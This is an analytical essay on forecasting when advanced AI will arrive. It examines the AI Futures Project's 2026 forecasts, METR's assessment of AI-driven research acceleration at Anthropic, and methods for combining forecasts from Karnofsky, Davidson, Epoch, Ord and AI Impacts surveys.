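The growth rate also comes mainly from asking staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model in use at the end of the period, was ahead of the company's long-term trend on the ECI. They calculated the rate as if a model that good had arrived when the trend predicted. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower.

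Kokotajlo defended using the doubling time by noting that it is unaffected if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. If the exaggeration grows, however, the estimated doubling time will be too short. Suppose staff were accurate at first but later reported three times the real gain. The real gain would then have risen from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings instead of 3.6, and the corrected doubling time would be about six months instead of 3.5.

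### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods had given "basically the same answer, independently" for when the Automated Coder would arrive, and took this as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and the group calculated the dates afterwards. A fourth comparison also gave similar dates. If events continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

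He made his final distribution slightly narrower than the model's and moved it one month earlier, to a median of November 2027. He had to narrow it by hand because a mixture of forecasts that agree is no narrower than the forecasts themselves.

Agreement between the methods would be impressive if their errors were independent. If each method's median had an independent error with a standard deviation of 18 months, three such medians would fall within six months of one another only about 3% of the time. When they do fall that close together, the likely explanations are that the errors are much smaller than supposed or that something shifted all three medians in the same direction. They could have shifted toward the truth, or toward a date favored by the person who chose the inputs.

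Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods four months after publishing a median of mid-2028 for the same milestone. Each method includes a requirement that nobody can check, such as a time horizon of one year, an uplift of 20 or a level of revenue. Someone who already expects the milestone in about two years may find the requirements that imply two years most plausible, without doing any arithmetic. In a note in the August update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the simplified uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

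The methods also share the model's projections of computing power and research progress, so their agreement is even weaker evidence. The comparison with *AI 2027* adds little independent evidence, because Kokotajlo co-wrote that scenario.

The group could have tested the agreement between the methods by giving each one to a different person, who would set the inputs without seeing the others' dates. Kokotajlo's three dates show that his beliefs about time horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another, but they are weaker evidence of when the technology will arrive than similar dates from people working separately would be.

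### Allowing for unknown errors

Kokotajlo knew of no other argument strong enough to move him far from the model's date. Lifland and Halstead used the same model with their own inputs and then allowed more for the chance that it was wrong. These were their final August forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
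| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved his forecast later to account for unknown limitations and mistakes, as he had in 2025. He now thought the 2025 adjustment had improved his forecast. He made a smaller one this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also suspected that a shortage of suitable training data would slow progress a little more than the model assumed.

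Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. A mixture produces the same figures if the model has a weight of 80% and the remaining 20% goes to an unspecified alternative with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. The first figure is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and the second is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Read this way, his adjustment implies about a one in five chance that a much slower account of AI progress is right.

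He had reasons to forecast either a later or an earlier date. Making AI systems behave reliably and reason well might become the bottleneck for coding. But early results from P-Zero Research, which was developing a test of research taste, suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

A model can be wrong in either direction, so an allowance for unknown errors should widen the forecast, which need not make every date later. Most of the widening is toward later years only because there is little room on the early side. Halstead's forecast has this shape. His 10% date is the same as Kokotajlo's, while his 90% date is 20 years later. Lifland's 10% date was five months later than theirs, which left him less prepared for evidence of fast progress.

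The August forecasts also assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier documents had implied that their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about this and some had in practice assumed no slowdown. Small changes between the updates may therefore reflect a change in what was being forecast.

### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

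From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

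METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its models, which would exaggerate their later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'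 models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely contributed fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

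Lifland and colleagues translated these findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the rate to 1.72 times the old one. The speed-up applies to AI research as a whole, which is a larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power and so speeds up by less than staff productivity does.

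In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The speed-up apparently came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had judged AI's contribution to research to be one of the quantities furthest behind the scenario.

### How much the model failed

A good forecast can give a 4% chance to something that then happens, since about one in 25 such events should happen. The result is also uncertain. If Anthropic was really progressing 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI was 1.32. If Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast but AI caused only half of the increase, it was 1.45. Both are less extreme than the result to which the model gave a chance of under 4%.

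A 4% chance that AI had sped up progress by at least 1.7 times means odds of 1 to 24. Someone who believed those odds would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speedup was that large as if it was smaller to reach even odds. METR's estimate hardly seems strong enough, since METR would not have been surprised by a total of 1.3. The group's willingness to accept 1.7 makes more sense if they never fully believed the model's 4%, which did not allow for the model being wrong.

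The group concluded that the model had been wrong. They tried changes to its inputs and structure that might explain the error, but reached no strong conclusion about the cause.

One possible source of error in the August calculation is the doubling time of the uplift gain. The forecasters had lengthened it from two months to 3.5 because they treated Mythos Preview as a temporary jump above a steady trend, but METR's findings suggest that the trend had become steeper. With Kokotajlo's other inputs and a doubling time of two months, the simplified formula would have given an Automated Coder in about May 2027, a year earlier than it did. This judgement is made in hindsight and still relies on surveys that deserve little trust, but it shows how a reasonable correction can remove evidence of a real change in the trend.

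All three methods fed into the same model of how AI speeds up research, and METR's result concerned that model. The methods' agreement on the date of the Automated Coder could not have revealed an error in it.

### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They said they had hurried and might have made errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. They now focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, and used several simple models alongside the existing one.

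| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continuing, with no further acceleration |
| Extending self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff estimates of their own speed-up |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 | The company's own classification |
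| Extending the extra uplift from each ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 | Self-reported uplift for the later date; no meaningful automation a year ago for the earlier |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Software improvements alone being enough to keep progress accelerating |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 | The existing model and inputs |

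The first method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It gives two dates because the group ran it with and without uncertainty in the inputs. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence about a year ahead, and the group inferred that the researcher would come before that.

For the last method, the group ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their usual distributions and discarded the runs that did not match METR's result. This is a standard way to update a model, but the model's makers had considered the remaining runs improbable. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 reaches a 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining runs, AI's research taste usually equals a typical human researcher's by September 2026, which helps to explain why they reach the milestone so soon. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 makes the date later, because it excludes many of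 the runs in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but they are not six independent estimates. Two of the methods rely on staff's estimates of their own uplift, and two are versions of the same model. Several methods also start from a recent acceleration at a single company. If METR overestimated that acceleration, or if it is temporary, several of the dates would move later together. However, most of the simple methods leave out the further acceleration that more automation would bring, so their dates could be too late.

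The forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030, by his own account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Large revisions, such as a jump of three years in one update, are consistent with good forecasting if they are rare enough. A coherent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of what he expects it might be tomorrow. Someone who gives an event a 15% chance therefore has at most a 30% chance of ever raising it to 50% or more, and about the same limits apply to anyone with similar beliefs. One can't judge a single jump by this rule. But if a forecaster repeatedly came to think events probable that he had recently thought very unlikely, he would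 be showing overconfidence, and an observer could detect this before any milestone arrived.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal, and so do the AI Futures Project's forecasters when they work from the published version.

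ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

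METR is more independent of Anthropic than a contractor might be, since it accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

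The self-reported figures are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of coding, Kokotajlo's August formula would put the Automated Coder less than four months away. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

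METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, objecting to its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. It also cited its own research showing that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The forecasters share some of these doubts and say the self-reports may be too optimistic. This affects the uplift extrapolation, which gives mid-2028, and one version of the ECI method, which gives December 2027. Smaller reported gains would probably make both dates later, but the straight-line extrapolation of research taste would still give 2027.

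### From benchmarks to ordinary work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the difference is growing. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

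Naam says this is because researchers need benchmark tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work contains fewer of those. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable detail.

His figures don't directly contradict METR's, because they come from other companies and measure the length of tasks instead of the speed of progress. The tasks people give AI may also become harder as it improves, which would hide some of its progress. But METR too warns that Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and may therefore exaggerate the acceleration. However, METR also says that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real effects.

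Naam's objection is strongest against the last step of the forecast. An Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher are both defined by what a company would be willing to do without, and a company needs someone to do the messy work as well as the checkable tasks. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast on its index and still reach either milestone later than the extrapolations suggest. To settle this, outsiders would need data from Anthropic like OpenAI's, covering the same months as METR's study.

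### Lower odds and an earlier warning

Mowshowitz accepts the acceleration but disagrees with the group's odds. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

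His disagreement with the group over 2027 is therefore modest. It may be a few percentage points or a few tens of points, since the group said only "likely" for the year as a whole. On either view, a planner would have to prepare both for the technology arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving that year.

Mowshowitz's other criticism is that METR's report should not have been such a surprise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks people who changed their minds greatly in November had given too little weight to what the companies were already saying. In April the AI Futures Project had deliberately given such claims limited weight. That was defensible when outsiders had few ways to check them, but METR's access to internal data has now provided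 one check, which mostly supported Anthropic on the speed of progress.

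## Mixing forecasts made by different people

In August 2026, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project disagreed by more than two years even though they used the same model. People who use different methods disagree much more. A planner without their own model has to combine published forecasts, and the forecasters have usually read one another's work.

### Karnofsky's summary of 2021

Karnofsky (2021), in *AI timelines*, summarized several years of research on the question, much of it by Open Philanthropy. He forecast when AI would be powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future". He relied mainly on a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which bases its forecast on little more than how long people have tried and failed to build such AI.

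| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | More than 10% | 50% | 67% |

Karnofsky combined these forecasts by judgement, without a formula. Equal weights would have given 57% by 2100 and about 38% by 2060, so he must have given Davidson's low figures less than a third of the weight. If he split the rest evenly between the other two sources, he gave Davidson's figures a weight of about 15% for 2100 and almost none for 2060.

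Karnofsky treated Davidson's forecast differently because it is a prior, meaning a starting point that further evidence should change. He used it to judge how strong the other evidence had to be, rather than weighing it against that evidence. Moving from 13% to 50% by 2060 takes evidence that favours arrival by then by about seven to one, and moving from 20% to 67% by 2100 takes eight to one. The survey and the anchors together would have to supply that evidence. Even seven to one seems high for them, because Karnofsky saw signs that the researchers in the survey weren't thinking very hard about the question, and nobody had tested the anchors.

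He also checked whether a date this century was too strange to take seriously. One projection from economic history implied that explosive growth would begin between 2043 and 2065, and a review of old AI predictions found that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was. Neither gave him a strong reason to reject the other forecasts.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* repeated the exercise and found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he cited. This checks his summary of the reports, but not the reports themselves.

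### The chance of success after 64 years of failure

Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research became a field, and heard only how much effort was going into it and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what that person should believe in 2021.

His starting point was the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule adds two imaginary trials to the real ones, one a success and one a failure. After 64 years of failed AI research, there would be one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year would be 1/66. Continuing the calculation for 16 years gives a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91%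 chance in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore let the number of imaginary trials vary. Suppose there were N of them, including one success, so that the chance in the first year is 1/N. After n years of failure there is still one success, now among N + n trials:

chance in the next year = 1 ÷ (N + n)

AGI does not become harder to build in this model. Each failure is evidence that the yearly chance was low all along.

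To get the chance over several years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each of them. The chance of failing next year is (N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n), the year after it is (N + n) ÷ (N + n + 1), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves a short formula for the next m years:

chance of arrival within m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, this is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%.

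The table shows Davidson's results for the chance by 2036 with other values of N and other starting years.

| N | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

(A computer comparable to the brain first became affordable around 2000, and philosophers began trying to represent thought as a system of symbols around 1650.)

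The starting year matters only if the number of failures is large compared with N. Someone who expected AGI to take a thousand years learns almost nothing from 64 years of failure, while someone who expected it within fifty learns a lot. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2% for every N in the table. Davidson thought this misleading because technology used to change so slowly. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the chance with N = 300 was 3.1%.

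N is therefore the important choice, and Davidson had little to base it on. He looked at 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for having picked successes. He also considered how often technology has transformed work and society, how many transformative technologies people were trying to build in 2020, and how long mathematical conjectures stay unsolved. He called all of these arguments "fairly weak" and settled on N = 300, though he considered anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. An N of 300 gives a 25% chance of success in the first century of research.

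### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computers than a year in 1960. Davidson allowed for this by redefining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent, which raised the chance of arrival by 2036 to about 8%. When he instead used a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system, the chance rose to about 15%, because computation was growing so fast that many more trials would fit into the next 16 years.

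He gave these three versions initial weights of 30% each and left 10% for AGI being impossible. A plain mixture with those weights gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, which was also his central estimate. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18%.

Davidson updated his weights by Bayes' rule, which changed them because the versions of his model gave different probabilities of seeing no AGI by 2020. For N = 10, 100 and 1,000, those probabilities are 12%, 61% and 94%. If the three versions start with equal weights, updating changes the weights to 7%, 36% and 56%, and reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

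A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, calls the framework useless because AI research had no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson partly addressed this by trying models in which AGI requires several separate achievements or a sequence of steps. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the yearly chance after about fifty years was within a factor of two of the simple version's. The simplifying assumption of identical trials therefore seems fairly harmless, but this result doesn't support N.

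A bigger limitation is that the framework leaves out, by design, how close AI seems to be. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, and the simple version will give a 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the following ten years. It would give the same figure if AI had not improved at all since 2020. Each further year without AGI also adds a year to the median remaining wait, which is N + n − 1 years and was 363 years in 2020.

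### Epoch AI's review of ten forecasts

In early 2023 Epoch AI reviewed five forecasts that came from explicit models and five that came mainly from judgement. Besides Cotra's anchors and Davidson's prior, the models were:

- an "insights" model, which guesses what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have made and extends the rate of discovery since 1945 in a straight line;
- a "phase transitions" model, which uses the number of times the economy doubled between past leaps in growth to estimate when the next leap is due;
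- a model of when someone could scan and simulate a whole human brain.

The judgements came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, Metaculus, Samotsvety (a team of forecasters with strong records), Cotra's 2022 update and Karnofsky's summary. Eight Epoch staff members weighted the models by how likely they thought the assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and the judgements by how likely they considered the forecasters to be well calibrated on this question.

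| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Davidson's prior | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Insights | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| **Models combined** | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
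| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Cotra's 2022 update | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| **Judgements combined** | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch combined the models in a weighted mixture because the models start from conflicting assumptions, and each weight can represent the probability that a model's assumptions are right. It combined people's judgements using the geometric mean of odds because each judgement already reflected many considerations.

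Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Epoch fitted a smooth curve to the dates each source gave and used it to estimate the other years. For Karnofsky, it used the figures for 2060 and 2100 but ignored the one for 2036. The resulting curve puts the chance by 2030 at 24%, although his only statement about the early years was "more than a 10% chance" by 2036. The models' combined chance by 2030 is also odd. It is 8%, as high as the highest of the five figures in the table, but those figures average about 6%. Epoch presumably averaged the fitted curves instead of the stated figures.

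The combined chance by 2050 depends more on the weights than on the formula, although Epoch warned that the formula matters more for the combined dates. Combining the models' stated figures with the geometric mean of odds instead of a mixture would lower the chance from 29% to 24%, while the eight staff members' individual weights give mixtures from 16% to 41%. One staff member put 83% on the biological anchors and another put 14%. Their mixtures give 69% and 33% by 2100, so only the first has a median this century. Averaging the staff's weights hides this disagreement, which was about whether to trust a detailed account of AI progress or a broad historical pattern.

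### The same evidence under several names

The ten forecasts provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasts would, because several of them draw on Cotra's work. Half the weight among the models is on her anchors. Her 2022 update used the same model with new inputs, and Karnofsky drew on her report, so 29% of the weight among the judgements also depends at least partly on her work. Davidson's prior, the main alternative, took figures for the price of computation from a draft of her report when it counted computation as trials. Epoch noticed that staff who trusted the anchors also tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast.

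Samotsvety and Metaculus also overlap. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, and together they have 63% of the weight among the judgements. Samotsvety's forecast had also recently moved to earlier dates, largely because its members had shifted from models like Davidson's towards models like Cotra's.

This overlap did not make the range from Epoch's formulas falsely narrow. But a reader could mistake the five judgements for separate confirmations, because their medians fall within 21 years of one another.

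The overlap is also a reason not to merge the two combined forecasts, whose medians are 44 years apart. Averaging them would count Cotra's model twice, once directly and once through the judgements of people who had read it. Epoch kept the forecasts separate, treating the models roughly as inputs to a prior and the judgements as conclusions. The judgements presumably also reflect recent progress that none of the five models captured, which would explain why they are earlier.

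### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Toby Ord argued that people should stop asking whether the advocates of early or late dates are right. He held that lasting disagreement among informed people calls for a wide distribution over arrival dates, whoever turns out to be right.

Forethought gives two reasons for holding a wide distribution. The first is that someone with a narrow distribution has to think it very unlikely that equally informed people see more clearly, though between equals that happens half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence they bring. The second reason is that many of the experts hold wide distributions themselves, even those known for predicting a single early or late year.

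Ord's own milestone is AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

He adds that mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable choice. The three had set out their views in a 2023 written dialogue, also titled *AI Timelines*. Their median forecasts for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

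A rough calculation shows what such a mixture looks like. Suppose that each expert's 80% interval ran from a fifth of their median wait to five times it, which is close to the spread of Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026, and that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The waits in years are then:

| Weights on Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
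| One third each | 1.7 | 13 | 97 |
| Half, a quarter, a quarter | 1.3 | 9 | 77 |
| A quarter, a quarter, half | 2.1 | 18 | 126 |
| Kokotajlo only | 0.8 | 4 | 20 |

The equal mixture looks much like Ord's own forecast. Under these assumptions, nearly two-thirds of the mixture's variance on the logarithmic scale comes from the uncertainty within each expert's forecast, and the rest comes from disagreement between the experts.

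This creates some tension between Ord's two reasons. A mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide, so mixing these three is justified only if the experts are overconfident. They may be, since on these assumptions Kokotajlo would have given only about a 3% chance to arrival after Erdil's median, and Erdil about the same chance to arrival before Kokotajlo's.

Not all the experts still have broad distributions for every milestone. In support of Ord, a reader of Forethought's essay cited the AI Futures Project's forecasts for superintelligence, in which Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. By August 2026, however, Kokotajlo's interval for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, was a little over three years wide.

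Other readers objected to Ord's milestone. One noted that his examples of transformative change, such as AI being able to take over or half of all people being permanently unemployable, are vague and very different from each other. Ord agreed, but replied that he wanted to know when work on AI's risks has to be finished, and that no precise definition captures this. With a precise milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, forecasters end up arguing about the last 1%, which may be jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Ord's choice makes the forecast more relevant but almost impossible to score.

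### Experts who are not equally informed

Ord's argument is weaker if some experts know more than others. The claim that a peer is right half the time holds when we know nothing else about the two people, but we know a little about Erdil and Kokotajlo. Between 2023 and early 2026, Erdil's median for automating remote work moved from about 2063 to 2045, while Kokotajlo's for roughly human-level AI moved from 2027 to 2030. The milestones changed slightly over that period, and a revision shows only what surprised the forecaster, not who will be right. Still, Erdil's correction was by far the larger, which is a modest reason to give Kokotajlo more weight.

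The table suggests that giving Kokotajlo half the weight instead of a third would bring the median forward by four years but leave an interval of more than 75 years. A narrow forecast would require ignoring the other two forecasters almost completely, and even then the range would be 19 years. Unequal knowledge is therefore a good reason to weight the forecasters unequally, but it does little to justify a narrow distribution.

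The choice of experts may matter more than their weights. Ord's three experts had all spent hundreds of hours on the question and were willing to give a probability distribution. People who think the question is confused rarely publish one, so a mixture leaves them out. Including them might add weight to late dates or to "never".

Another commenter on the essay, who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, said that accounting for other experts' opinions made little difference to their forecast. It moved the median a bit later but also raised the chance of a very early date. The commenter usually states a forecast closer to their own view, to avoid what they called "deference cascades".

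Ord's rule sets the width of a forecast by how much experts disagree, so it works only if they publish what they thought before they listened to one another. Suppose three experts each move their median halfway towards the group's average out of modesty. Their disagreement halves, and anyone following the rule would narrow their forecast, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

### Whether a broad forecast can keep up with the evidence

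A forecaster who keeps a distribution wide as a matter of policy might update it too slowly when the evidence changes, but width alone doesn't cause this. Ord gives a one in five chance of arrival within five years, so he would reach even odds after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if the technology arrives in that period as if it doesn't. A forecaster who was confident of a late date, and gave those years 5%, would need evidence that is nineteen times as likely.

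Metaculus's average forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about 5 years away within five years. If the earlier forecast had the broad spread assumed in the table above, it gave a 10% chance of arrival within ten years, and five years later the chance of arrival by that same date was 50%. A coherent forecaster has at most a one in five chance of ever raising a 10% probability to 50%, so the revision was unusual but not unreasonable. Someone who had been nearly certain of a date fifty years away could not have made it without admitting that the earlier forecast was badly wrong.

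Letting disagreement alone set the width of the combined forecast is risky. Some informed people will probably disagree until the technology arrives, and Ord expects the uncertainty to last until then. His rule has no point at which strong evidence should outweigh the remaining dissenters. A mixture also moves only as fast as its members' forecasts do. If Kokotajlo alone had cut his median from four years to one, the median of the equally weighted mixture would have fallen only from 13 years to about 10. This slow response is useful protection against an overreaction by Kokotajlo, but it causes a harmful delay if he has noticed something before the others.

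A forecaster using the mixture could respond sooner by changing the weights, but forecasts of arrival dates alone provide little basis for doing so. In the equal mixture, three years without arrival would reduce Kokotajlo's weight from 33% to 24% and raise Erdil's to 40%, however much AI had improved in the meantime. To give more weight to the expert who foresaw the improvement, the forecaster would also need to know what each expert had expected AI to be able to do by then.

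## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI

Organisers of surveys and forecasting panels ask many people for arrival dates, and often also for predictions about the next year or two, which they can score. Each respondent privately weighs whatever seems relevant, such as recent products, difficulties in their own research or forecasts they have read, and reports a few numbers. The organiser then pools the numbers with a formula, so the published result blends the respondents' unstated models. Anyone with the answers can pool them again with a different formula, but nobody can inspect or correct the reasoning behind them.

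### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts asked when machines will be able to do everything that people do, and divided respondents at random between two wordings of the question. Of the respondents, 1,714 answered about every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and 774 about every occupation ("full automation of labor").

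Each person supplied three points on a curve, for example the years by which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then averaged the curves at each year to form a mixture with equal weights. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the respondents he checked. One person had given a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But when he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the pooled result hardly changed.

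Other pooling formulas mostly fail on these answers. Averaging the dates doesn't work because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for when full automation of labour would reach even odds was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The geometric mean of odds also fails, because many people answered 0% or 100%. The remaining options are the mixture and the median answer at each year. The median gives a narrower distribution, and Adamczewski preferred it mainly for convenience, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

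The 2023 survey was the third in the series. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. These dates come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
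| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
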